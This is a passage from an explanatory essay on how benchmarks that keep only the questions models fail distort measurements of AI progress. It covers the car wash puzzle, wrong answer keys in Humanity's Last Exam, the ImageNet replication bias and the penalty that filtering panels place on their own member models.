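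Models that search the web can find leaked material without retraining. Perplexity's Sonar Pro found a page about the 100-metre version and cited its analysis in support of walking. The leaked answer was wrong, so it made the failure more likely to last.

In *The Carwash Test*, chorrocks used a version with a dirty car and a car wash 100 feet away, and roughly half of nine systems failed over twenty runs. Some testers try to keep the puzzle from leaking into later training data. *The Carwash Test*, a page that sets out the method for the same wording, says to ask once in a fresh chat and then delete it. Deleting the chat may keep it out of the data, but developers can still collect public discussion of the puzzle.

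### Fresh questions of the same kind

Fresh variants are a better check, because a repair or a leak should fix the answer to the famous question without improving answers to the variants.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote many such questions for *The Model Says Walk*. Their first set has 142 basic scenarios in which an unstated requirement makes the obvious choice wrong. In one group, an object has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash. They ran each question ten times on each of 14 models, six of which Wunderlich had also tested.

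| Model | Car wash question, right out of 10 | New questions of the same kind, right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 42% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 60% |

For five of the six models, the famous question was much harder than the new ones. The tests differ in format, but part of the gap probably comes from the short distance, because 50 metres is a strong misleading cue. Li and colleagues wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the misleading cue for 19 scenarios, and average accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the cue weakened. People also had a reason to share the version that fooled the most models.

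This is another selection effect. If someone tests an old model on the famous question and a new model on fresh variants, the new model will tend to look better even if the two are equally good. A fair comparison requires testing both models on both the famous question and the variants.

OpenAI's models come close to such a comparison. GPT-5.2 scored 0 out of 10 on the original question in February, while GPT-5.4 answered "drive" the one time it was asked in the 50-yard poll. On the new questions, GPT-5.4 scored 61% and GPT-5.2 scored 63%. A repair or a leak would produce this pattern, improving answers to the famous question but not to similar ones. But Opus 4.1 also went from 0 out of 10 to answering "drive" in the same poll, almost certainly without retraining, so GPT-5.4's single answer is too little to show that OpenAI fixed anything.

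A gap can also arise without a leak. GPT-OSS-120B is an open model, which anyone can download and run unchanged, and Opper had already tested it in February. Li and colleagues measured how likely it was to answer "walk" or "drive" to six phrasings of a 100-metre version of the question. It favoured driving on all six, but got only a third of the related questions right.

They then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. All seven models in this experiment leaned less toward walking as the distance grew, even for the car wash, where distance should not matter. The need to bring the car shifted every model toward driving by a roughly constant amount. GPT-OSS-120B had only a slight preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so this shift was enough to change its answer to driving. It got the car wash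 question right largely because it favoured walking less in general.

### Versions where walking is right

A model that has learned to say "drive" whenever it sees a walk-or-drive puzzle will also pass the original test. To catch this, Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a word or two. The requirement applies in only one version of each pair. For example, the user might have to move a couch in that version and a lamp in the other. Human raters confirmed that the better choice changes between versions. Ten models, as their developers offered them in July 2026, then answered each version seven times.

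The score, called selectivity, is

S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often the model makes the choice the requirement calls for when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it makes the same choice when the requirement does not apply. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always says "drive" scores 0, although it would get full marks on the car wash question.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the right choice almost every time when the requirement applied, but in 18% of the trials where it didn't apply, the model acted as if it did. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 92% and 31%. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a selectivity of 0.88, scored above the human raters' 0.87. The raters' score is somewhat inflated because scenarios were kept or dropped based on the raters' agreement.

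The models still did worst on questions like the car wash one. When an object had to be at the destination, they answered correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 answered correctly 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

The pairs also give a rough test for rote learning. If the famous question had taught models to say "drive" in any similar situation, we would expect them to over-apply this kind of requirement more than other kinds, but they did not. A model could still have memorized the answer to the exact car wash question.

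Paired scoring also raises doubts about prompts that seem to fix the failure. Li and colleagues tried three general reasoning prompts on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. Jo tested only a question whose correct answer is "drive", so some of the gains Jo found could come from prompts pushing models toward that answer. However, all 100 of Sonnet 4.6's replies in the March test mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

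### Questions rewritten until a model failed

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues studied salience bias, which they think causes the car wash failure. A model shows this bias when prominent details, such as numbers, distract it from an unstated requirement. They built 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, with an average of six distracting numbers each. In one, a shopper plans to pay at a supermarket with amusement-park tokens and asks how much change to expect.

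Experts wrote the first questions, and AI models produced more. One of four strong models then attempted each draft question. If the model failed because of the trap and the wording sounded natural, the draft could enter the set. If the model avoided the trap, another model rewrote the draft to hide the trap better. The researchers then repeated the attempt five times and kept the question only if most results matched the first. This removes most one-off slips, but the set still consists of questions chosen because models fail them.

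The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 came second with 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. A model that noticed the problem but still calculated an answer failed. Wu and colleagues say that the set exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how often they occur in everyday use. Treating the low scores as typical performance would make jaggedness look worse than it is.

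All 12 models failed the same 207 questions. If each model's failures had been unrelated to the others', all 12 would have shared only about 16, so the failures were not just accidents of individual models.

The models often had the knowledge they needed. For four models, the researchers took the cases where the model had noticed the trap but complied anyway, and asked it directly whether the impossible step was possible. The models answered correctly at least 90% of the time. Some of those failures would have disappeared on a plain retest, but chance can't explain a recovery this large. GLM-5.1 passed only 26% of the questions when the researchers reran the whole set on it without extra instructions.

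Telling GLM-5.1 to check first whether the task was feasible raised its score to 57%. The set has no comparable requests that are feasible, so this gain doesn't show whether the instruction also made the model reject sensible plans.

The newest models in these results, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, are both older than Fable 5.2, the model Mollick tried in November. His impression that simple errors have largely disappeared may also hold for car-wash questions, but a correct answer to the original question would not be enough to show that.

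## Humanity's Last Exam: hard questions kept because models failed them

Wu and colleagues kept their trick questions only if a model got them wrong. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) used much the same filter for very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, released the exam in January 2025. By then the best models scored above 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, so it could show little further progress. HLE has 2,500 questions, from mathematics to the humanities.

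HLE is a failure-filtered benchmark, meaning its makers kept questions because models got them wrong. It is therefore a very large list of discovered failures, with almost two years of later results. A low score on HLE is not by itself a sign of jaggedness, because almost any person would fail most of it too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a counterpart at the easy end.

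### How a question got in

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and researchers, wrote questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) in return for co-authorship and a chance at part of a $500,000 prize pool. Each question came with a written solution and an answer, which was either short and exact, such as a number or a name, or a choice from at least five options.

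The contributor then had to try the question on a panel of leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For questions without images, the panel also included o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. An exact-answer question could go forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward if no more than one model got it right.

The looser rule for multiple choice allows for lucky guesses. Suppose six models each pick at random from five options. All six will be wrong on only 26% of questions, so a rule requiring every model to fail would throw out most questions even if no model knew any of the answers. Allowing one correct answer keeps 66% of them. On the questions that are kept, the models will have averaged 10% during the check. On a new run they will average 20%, though they haven't changed.

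Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the model check. Reviewers with graduate degrees then reviewed these in two rounds. In the first, they helped contributors improve their questions, and in the second, they and the organizers chose which to accept. The instructions did not require reviewers to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

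### Why the early scores were low but not zero

On the final set of 2,500 questions, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say the scores are low partly by design, because they tried to remove any question the models could answer. They attribute the remaining correct answers to noise and lucky guesses, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Summer Yue of Scale AI had said much the same when the models began answering a few questions correctly in the final round of testing.

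Every panel model scored zero on the exact-answer questions during the check, because any correct answer would have kept the question out. But some of those failures were bad luck. If six models each have a 10% chance of answering a question, all six will fail it 53% of the time. The question then enters the exam as one that no model could answer, even though each of the six still has a 10% chance of answering it.

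Guessing adds to this. About a quarter of HLE is multiple choice, so a model that picked options at random could score up to about 5% on the whole exam. The three panel models above scored no higher.

These scores are close to a retest of the failures found in the check, although reviewers had changed some of the wording in between. For each of those three models, fewer than 5% of the failures went away, compared with 45% in the earlier example of 10,000 questions. The share is smaller here because the questions were screened with a panel of models, and a question that several models all get wrong is seldom one that any of them missed by chance.

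The filter also puts the panel's own models at a disadvantage. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows that a model's own vote in such a filter can never raise its score on the questions kept, only lower it. The effect looks small in HLE. In the 1 April results from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), which covers the questions without images, panel member o1-mini scored 4.1%, while two models from outside the panel, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 5.5% and 4.7%. The filter probably lowered o1-mini's score somewhat, since it was much the strongest of the three at mathematics, but the margins of error, just under one point each, overlap.

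### A test that started at exactly zero

ZeroBench, a 2025 set of 100 questions about images, used a stricter filter. Its makers removed questions until every model they tested scored zero. According to EvalScope's *ZeroBench*, a guide to running the test, that zero is for one attempt with greedy decoding (temperature zero).

We can infer almost nothing from that zero about how the models would do on a second run. A model with a 20% chance of answering each question correctly could still have scored zero in the filtering run, because the makers would have dropped every question it got right. On a retest it would score about 20%, and anyone comparing that with the published zero would mistake the difference for a breakthrough on a test thought to be impossible.

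EvalScope adds that no model achieved 5/5 reliability, or pass^5. That is a weak check, because a score of zero rules out only questions that a model answers reliably, not those it answers sometimes. The model with a 20% chance would be right all five times on an average of 0.03 of the 100 questions, so it would almost certainly score zero too. Yet it would get about 67 of the questions right at least once in five tries.

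HLE's organizers kept questions that a panel model later got right, so the published starting accuracy was a few per cent, which is a less misleading baseline than zero.

### Wrong answer keys pass the filter

A filter that keeps only the questions models fail also keeps nearly every question whose official answer is wrong, while removing sound questions that models can solve. When the official answer is wrong, a model that works out the right answer fails the question, and so does a model that makes a different mistake from the contributor's. A model passes only if it happens to make the same mistake as the contributor.

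Let w be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, and s the share of the sound ones that models solve. If every question with a wrong key survives, the share of wrong keys among the questions kept is

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s)).

With 5% wrong keys at submission, this gives:

| Sound questions that models solve | Wrong keys among the questions kept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 80% | 21% |
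| 95% | 51% |

The better the models on the panel, the larger the share of surviving questions that are flawed. If someone built a new exam this way with a panel that could solve 95% of sound questions, half of the questions left would contain mistakes by their writers.

About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19%, passed HLE's check. At that rate, wrong answer keys in 3% of attempts would be enough to make 16% of the surviving keys wrong. This estimate is rough, because some attempts were presumably rewordings of the same question, and expert review will have caught some of the errors. But reviewers who could stop after five minutes would have had difficulty catching subtle errors.

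### What the audits found

The clearest count of wrong official answers comes from physics. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, were selecting HLE questions to study whether AI models can find errors in other models' reasoning. They took the exact-answer physics questions without images, removed those that needed only recall, and closely reviewed the remaining 99. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them. Because the sample is small, the true rate for such questions could be between about 10% and 25%.

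They also dropped 11 questions during the work, some because they were contradictory or allowed more than one good answer. One, about metal fatigue, required a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The official answer used ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model that chose it was marked wrong however well it reasoned.

Wrong answer keys had a large effect on scores. Three models from 2026 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered the 79 remaining questions, and 65% of their answers were right according to the corrected keys. Of those 79 questions, 14 had needed corrections. If the models did as well on those 14 as on the rest, the original keys would have lowered their score by about 11 percentage points.

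FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues responded that experts disagreed with the official answer 15.4% of the time overall and about 18% of the time in biology, chemistry and health. Some of those disagreements may reflect the expert's mistake rather than an error in HLE.

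The widest audit covered all 2,500 questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, a project by Alibaba, which also makes the Qwen models, had outside experts judge each question, its answer and its written solution. They also ran several strong models eight times on each question to see whether anyone could reproduce the official answer. They sorted the exam into three groups:

| Verdict | Questions | Share of the exam |
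|---|---|---|
| Sound as released | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The share of HLE that is broken is probably below 73%, because the repairs include faulty written solutions and notation as well as wrong answers, and "uncertain" often means that the reviewers lacked the right specialist. The effect on scores is a better guide. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on the questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, they make up roughly a quarter of the exam.

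That figure may be a little high. Zhai and colleagues used model answers to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so their audit was more likely to find an error in a question that models had already answered correctly. Experts made the final decisions, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Failures that no improvement can remove

A failure caused by a wrong answer key looks exactly like a lasting weakness because, unlike a chance failure, it persists in the same model and in every better one. Retesting strengthens this impression, since the model's correct answer is marked wrong every time.

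Wrong answer keys also account for a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose 16% of all HLE answers are wrong, the rate in the physics audit, and that no model ever matches them. Wrong keys would then have caused about one in six of the best model's failures when the top score was 8%, and would cause more than a third at a score of 55%. A model that answered every sound question correctly would score 84%, and all of its failures would be due to errors in the exam. Anyone who now collects the HLE questions that no model has solved, as evidence of what AI can't do, will therefore include many bad ones.

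The remedy is to have experts check the official answer to any question that models keep failing, starting with questions where several models agree on a different answer. If strong models reached that answer independently, their agreement is good evidence that the official one is wrong, though models trained on similar text can share a mistake.

### From 8% to 68%

Scores rose fast. The August 2025 figure below is Scale AI's, as copied in the online encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*. The figure for a year later comes from the *Humanity's Last Exam* results page of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm.

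| Date | Questions | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Full exam | o1 | 8.0% |
| April 2025 | Text only | Not named here | 18.6% |
| August 2025 | Full exam | GPT-5 | 25.3% |
| August 2026 | Original exam | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% |
| October 2026 | HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |

HLE-Diamond is a refined version of the exam, also from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with it in its overall index of model ability on 27 October. The firm gives each model one attempt at each question, without tools such as web search, and the model must write its own answer. GPT-6 Astra came second with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 60%. With 1,000 questions asked once each, each score has a margin of error of about three points either way.

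The 68% is not directly comparable with the older scores because it comes from a refined version of the exam. Removing wrong answer keys would raise scores without any change in the models, while removing easy questions would lower them. To connect the two series, someone would have to run the same model on both versions.

Regression to the mean can explain very little of the rise from 8.0% to 55.5% on the original exam. The early scores came from new runs made after the check that selected the questions, so they excluded most of the one-off bad luck in that check. If the series had started from the panel's score of zero, regression would explain only the first few points of the rise.

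The filter selected questions that were hard for one panel of models, so a later model with different weaknesses could also score higher without being more capable. But models from outside the panel were available at the start, and they did not do much better. Grok 2 scored 3.0% on the full exam, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a newer reasoning model, scored 6.6%. Even on the generous assumption that the filter accounts for five points, more than 40 of the 47 points have another cause.

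Changes to the test explain some of them. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis updated its grading of several tests, including HLE, and reported that this raised scores slightly. The different organizations also used different sets of questions. Correcting the exam can have a larger effect. Zhai and colleagues' repairs added 7 to 10 points, about as much as o1 scored in total, but they can't explain high scores on the uncorrected questions.

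Leaked answers are harder to rule out. The organizers published most of the questions with their answers and solutions, so later models may well have seen them in training. They also held back a small set of questions, and a model that had memorized the published ones should do worse on those. A model that gives an official answer known to be wrong has probably seen it, unless it made the same mistake as the contributor.

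The physics study gives some evidence that much of the gain is real ability. Yeadon and colleagues had each model write its solution in numbered steps, then combined the judgments of physicists and AI models to identify the first false step, if any. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 130 had no error in the reasoning. A model that had guessed the answer, or memorized only the answer, would seldom produce a sound derivation. One that had also memorized the published solution might, but these models could probably do the physics in most of the questions they answered correctly.

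So most of HLE's original failures were real, and most have since disappeared. That favours the passing view, at least for hard questions with definite answers. The remaining failures are more common on knowledge questions. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge questions. Models may lack obscure facts that rarely appear in their training text, but the answer keys may also be less reliable. An answer that rests on a specialist convention or a single old source is harder to verify than a derivation, which an expert can often check from start to finish. Zhai and colleagues left questions with such answers in their uncertain group. Until specialists have checked the knowledge questions that the best models still fail, we can't rule out that faulty answer keys explain some of the 20-to-28-point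 gap.

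## Coding and knowledge tests filtered by a panel of models

Most questions in Humanity's Last Exam were far too hard for the models used to filter them, so few of the failures went away on new attempts. Coding tasks and ordinary exam questions are closer to what models can do, so more of a model's failures during filtering may be due to chance. The earliest careful measurement of a similar selection effect comes from image recognition, where the noise was in people's ratings.

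### The rebuilt ImageNet test

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. By 2019 researchers had been improving classifiers against the same test images for almost ten years, and many suspected that the classifiers had become fitted to those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 10,000 new images, collected by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, with the best one falling from 83% to 72%.

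Recht and colleagues concluded that the classifiers scored lower on the new test because its images were slightly harder, although they had tried to match the difficulty of the old ones. Fitting to the old images was probably not the cause. It should have hurt the newest classifiers most, since their developers had the most chances to tune them. But the ranking hardly changed, and a classifier that scored one point higher on the old test typically scored about 1.1 points higher on the new one.

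Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old ones using people's ratings. At least ten paid workers judged whether each candidate photograph from Flickr showed the named object. The share who said yes is the image's selection frequency, and a high value means the object is easy to recognize. The researchers collected the same ratings for a sample of the old images, then chose new images with a similar spread of values. This choice strongly affected the scores. When they instead took the candidates with the highest selection frequencies, classifiers scored 2 points higher than on the original test.

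Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the flaw in the matching. Ten ratings give only a noisy estimate of how easy an image is. The candidates were raw search results, many of them poor, while the old ImageNet images had already passed a quality check. So if eight of ten workers accepted both a candidate and an old image, the candidate was likely to be worse than its rating suggested and the old image better.

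Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few of the fair coins will land heads all ten times and appear to match the rigged ones. On the next ten flips, those fair coins will land heads about half the time.

In a simplified version of their argument, the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution among the old images. With n ratings per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set has the intended quality, and the remaining (α + β)/(n + α + β) is no better than the unfiltered candidates. The Beta formula for a question's failure rate uses the same weights. If α and β are both 2, ten ratings per image leave 29% of the matched set no better than the unfiltered candidates.

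To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers rate each image, with old and new images mixed together. Recht and colleagues had recorded an average selection frequency of 73% for the new images and 71% for the old ones. The fresh ratings averaged 80.7% for the new images and 85.2% for the old ones, so the new images now looked clearly harder instead of slightly easier. Both averages rose, probably because the second study admitted only workers with good records, but the workers could not tell which test an image came from.

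Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how classifiers would have done if the new images had matched the old ones. They gave more weight to new images with high selection frequencies until both sets had the same spread of frequencies. Forty ratings are still noisy, so they corrected the estimate further in two separate ways. They used the jackknife, which recalculates the result with one rating left out at a time and uses the changes to estimate the remaining bias. They also used a statistical model of the true selection frequencies.

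| Estimate | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original measurement | 11.7 points |
| Matched on the 40 new ratings | 5.7 points |
| Same, with the jackknife correction | 4.6 points |
| Statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

By the last estimate, about 70% of the drop came from choosing images by a noisy rating. The classifiers may still have had a real weakness on new images, but the original test made it look about three times as large. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching using only the original ratings, with five per image instead of ten. The drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was the cause.

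### Why a model's own vote can only lower its score

Some newer tests use models' answers instead of human ratings to select questions. BigCodeBench-Hard, for example, contains 148 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench. According to *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), each hard task had to require more than two software libraries, have a longer solution than average, and be solved by fewer than half of the models tested.

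Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They gave MMLU's questions to eight small models, four of them versions of Meta's Llama 2, and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four models answered correctly. They then added questions from other sources, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and had experts review the result.

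A model on the filtering panel is at a disadvantage on the questions kept, because its own vote can't raise its score on them. Li's proof of this applies when the same answers are used to filter the questions and to score the model.

Suppose that a panel of models A, B, C and D filters a test, and a question stays only if fewer than half of them solve it, which means at most one. A's result makes no difference if B, C and D all fail a question, which then stays, or if two or three of them solve it, in which case it is removed. A's result matters only when exactly one of the other three solves the question. The question then stays if A fails it and is removed if A solves it.

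In a numerical example, B, C and D all fail 60 questions, and A solves 12 of those. Exactly one of B, C and D solves another 40, and A solves 20 of those. The filter keeps the 60 questions and the 20 others that A failed, so A scores 12 out of 80. In a second version, an outside model, E, replaces A on the panel. E also solves 20 of the same 40 questions, but A solves only 10 of those 20.

| Fourth panel member | Questions kept | A solves | A's score |
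|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| E | 80 | 22 | 27.5% |

Replacing A's vote with E's removes 10 questions, all of which A failed, and adds 10 others, all of which A solved. A's score can't fall as a result. In general, if the swap removes e questions and adds l, the penalty for voting is

[e × s + l × (1 − s)] / N,

where N is the number of questions kept when A votes and s is A's score when E votes in its place. Neither term can be negative. Here the penalty is (10 × 0.275 + 10 × 0.725)/80, or 12.5 percentage points.

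The formula doesn't show how much of the penalty is bad luck. If A has an even chance of solving each of the 40 contested questions, then on a second attempt it should solve about 10 of the 20 it failed. Its score would rise to about 27.5%, and the whole penalty would disappear. If A always solves the same 20 and always fails the other 20, it will score 15% again. Scoring A on fresh answers therefore separates bad luck in the vote from a stable weakness.

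### How large the penalty was

Li measured the penalty using stored results from more than 120 models on BigCodeBench and 75 on MMLU. For each panel size, he drew 100 random panels and applied the published voting rules. He then replaced one panel member with an outside model and compared that member's score with its score when the same outsider replaced a different member. This comparison controls for any general change in difficulty caused by the outsider.

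| Test | Penalty with 8 panel models | Penalty with the largest panel |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 4.07 points | 0.39 points (96 models) |
| MMLU | 6.48 points | 1.03 points (64 models) |

The penalty shrinks as the panel grows because a single vote decides fewer questions. On BigCodeBench, doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty. On MMLU, the penalty fell more slowly, from about 9.8 points with four models to 1.03 with 64.

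A penalty of 4 to 6 points can mislead someone comparing two similar models, but it doesn't necessarily disrupt a whole ranking. Li compared how models ranked on the BigCodeBench-Hard tasks with how they ranked on all 1,140 tasks. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 switched order. Random selections of 148 tasks usually switched between 615 and 975 pairs, so the smaller number of tasks could explain the changes.

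### The same models with a different prompt

BigCodeBench presents each coding task in two formats. Complete gives a detailed technical description, and Instruct gives a short request in ordinary language. Li had panels of models vote with their answers to the Complete version, then scored the panel members on their answers to the Instruct version, which played no part in the selection.

With eight models on the panel, the penalty was 4.05 points on the answers used in the vote and 1.24 points on the answers in the other format. Li repeated this with panels of 4 to 64 models and with the two formats swapped. The penalty on the other format was always between 31% and 34% of the penalty on the answers used in the vote.

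So about two thirds of the disadvantage was specific to the answers used for selection. The remaining third came from tasks that a model tended to fail in either format. A general difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain that third, because ten models outside the panels showed almost none of this effect.

This is only an approximate retest, because the same model gives new answers to the same tasks but from a different prompt. Li had only one stored run for each model in each format. A model might reliably solve a task when given a detailed description and reliably fail it when given a short request. That difference would be included in the two thirds even though it isn't due to chance. A retest with the original prompt would probably preserve more than a third of the penalty, so two thirds is best read as an upper limit on the share due to chance.

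The fraction also doesn't apply to every failure on a filtered test. The penalty comes only from tasks where a single vote decided the outcome, and models probably answered those less consistently than tasks that nearly every model failed. Such widely failed tasks are common. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), all six models tested failed the same 76 of the 148 BigCodeBench-Hard tasks. Each model failed between 68% and 77% of the tasks, so if their failures were unrelated, all six would have failed at most about 31 of the same tasks, and bad luck in individual answers can't explain the rest.

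Some shared failures come from flaws in the test, such as the wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised test of AI systems on software projects, includes a task that no system had solved in the first version. The original instructions left out a requirement. Once the instructions included it, all five systems tested solved the task.

### Models related to a panel member

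A filter can also disadvantage a model that was not on the panel but shares weaknesses with one that was. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied an extreme case in which a single model does all the filtering. They used four language tests and 18 now-obsolete models. For each model, they removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer using that model's internal representation of the text, then scored all 18 models on the remaining questions.

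The scored models were trained separately from the filtering models, but some shared a pretrained base with them, which is the general-purpose model that developers train further for a particular task. A model usually fell several places in the ranking when the filtering model shared its base, and it never rose. Because the disadvantage carried over to a separately trained copy, it can't have been due only to chance in one set of answers.

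Strong filters also made the rankings unstable. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After one of the strongest models filtered the questions, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. With the scores so close together, a few lucky answers could move a model several places. Human labellers also agreed least on the questions that remained, so the rankings depended heavily on questions with disputable official answers.

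Li tested the effect on panels using seven model lines, or groups of related models such as Qwen and Mistral. For each line, he compared two eight-model panels, the first with four members from the line and the second with one. Other models from the same line, which had never voted, scored 0.66 points lower on the first panel's questions than on the second's, relative to models of similar ability from other lines. The effect appeared in six of the seven lines and was below 1 point in each. Li scored these models on the format that had not been used for voting, so the effect reflects weaknesses that related models share.

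On BigCodeBench, as the panel grew, the part of a member's penalty that came from its own vote kept falling, but the part that came from the votes of related models stayed between 0.09 and 0.25 points.

MMLU-Pro allows a test on a real panel of eight filter models, four of them from the Llama 2 family. Li matched the text of MMLU and MMLU-Pro and found that 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 questions had survived unchanged. For five of the filter models, he had results on those questions from separate runs that were not used in the filtering. On average, these five did 1.68 points worse on the surviving questions than models of similar overall ability. The larger of the two Llama 2 models in this group did 5.4 points worse, while Yi-6B, another filter model, did about 1 point better than its comparison group.

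The average loss is more likely to reflect stable weaknesses than bad luck in the vote, because these were new runs with ordinary MMLU prompts. The loss is about a quarter of the 6.48 points that Li found for random eight-model panels scored on the same answers used in the vote. The comparison is loose because the real panel was not random and expert reviewers removed more questions after the vote. Li could not separate the reviewers' effect from the panel's.

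The choice of panel changed the order of some models. When Li added 79 models built from the filter models, 36 pairs reversed their order by more than chance could explain. In each of those pairs, the model that fell behind came from Llama 2.

Among models unrelated to the panel, most changes in order were between weak models. The 31 weakest scored between 24% and 27% on the surviving questions, where guessing gives 25%, so their order was largely luck. Among models that scored at least 30% on those questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than on a random selection of questions.

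### Comparing an old model with a new one

When people use a filtered test to measure progress, the old model was often on the panel, but the new model usually did not exist when the test was filtered. In the example with models A to E, suppose a new model is exactly as good as A but solves a different half of the contested questions. It would score about 27.5% on the published test, compared with A's 15%. A reader would see 12.5 points of progress and might mistake it for evidence that jaggedness is passing.

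Collecting fresh answers from the old model, with the same prompt and settings as the new model, removes the effect of bad luck in the old model's vote. It doesn't remove the effect of the old model's consistent weaknesses, which the filter also selected for. On BigCodeBench, about a third of the penalty remained even when both the answers and the prompt format had changed.

Removing that part requires choosing questions without using the old model's results. If a test's makers publish each panel member's result on every candidate question, anyone can rerun the filter with an outside model in place of the old one. Li recommends publishing those results, along with the names of the panel members, their model lines and the exact voting rule, including how it treats ties. He also recommends reporting the scores of panel members and related models separately from the rest.

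Another method is to split the models into two groups, using one group's answers to choose the questions and the other's to compare scores. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, split the models by company in this way and chose questions that favoured no family of models. On four of five tests, models with nearly equal scores changed places more often on the chosen questions than on comparable random selections. A lead of less than a point between two models may therefore depend on which questions the test includes, even when neither model's answers were used to choose them.

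If the new model is from the same line as a panel member, it may share some of the old model's disadvantage, which would hide a little real progress. Li's results suggest the effect would usually be less than a point, so it matters mainly when two models' scores are close.

The simplest safeguard is to run both models on the full set of questions, before filtering. The full set acts like a control group, provided that no one used the models' failures to build it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* shows how much the gap between two models can differ between the filtered and full sets. It classifies 51 of its 642 tasks as Hard, based on model failures and a further expert review. OpenAI's Astra solved 46 of the 51 and Google's Gemini solved 30, a gap of 31 percentage points. The two tied on the other 591 tasks, so the same 16-task difference is 2.5 points on the full test.

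Some of that gap may also depend on the conditions of a single run. Gemini reached the 50-minute time limit on 78 tasks across the full test and failed 13 of them. Rerunning both systems would show how many of Gemini's 21 failures on the Hard tasks recur.

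## Humanity's First Exam: easy questions chosen because a model slipped

In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Kelly (2026) announced Google DeepMind's test of whether models can answer easy questions every time. Humanity's First Exam (HFE), released on 24 November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four similar questions, and 316 of the prompts include an image. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

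Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that nearly every model on its panel failed. Humanity's First Exam kept a question if any one model failed it once in several attempts, so many more of its questions could have been included because of a chance error.

### One miss in twenty attempts

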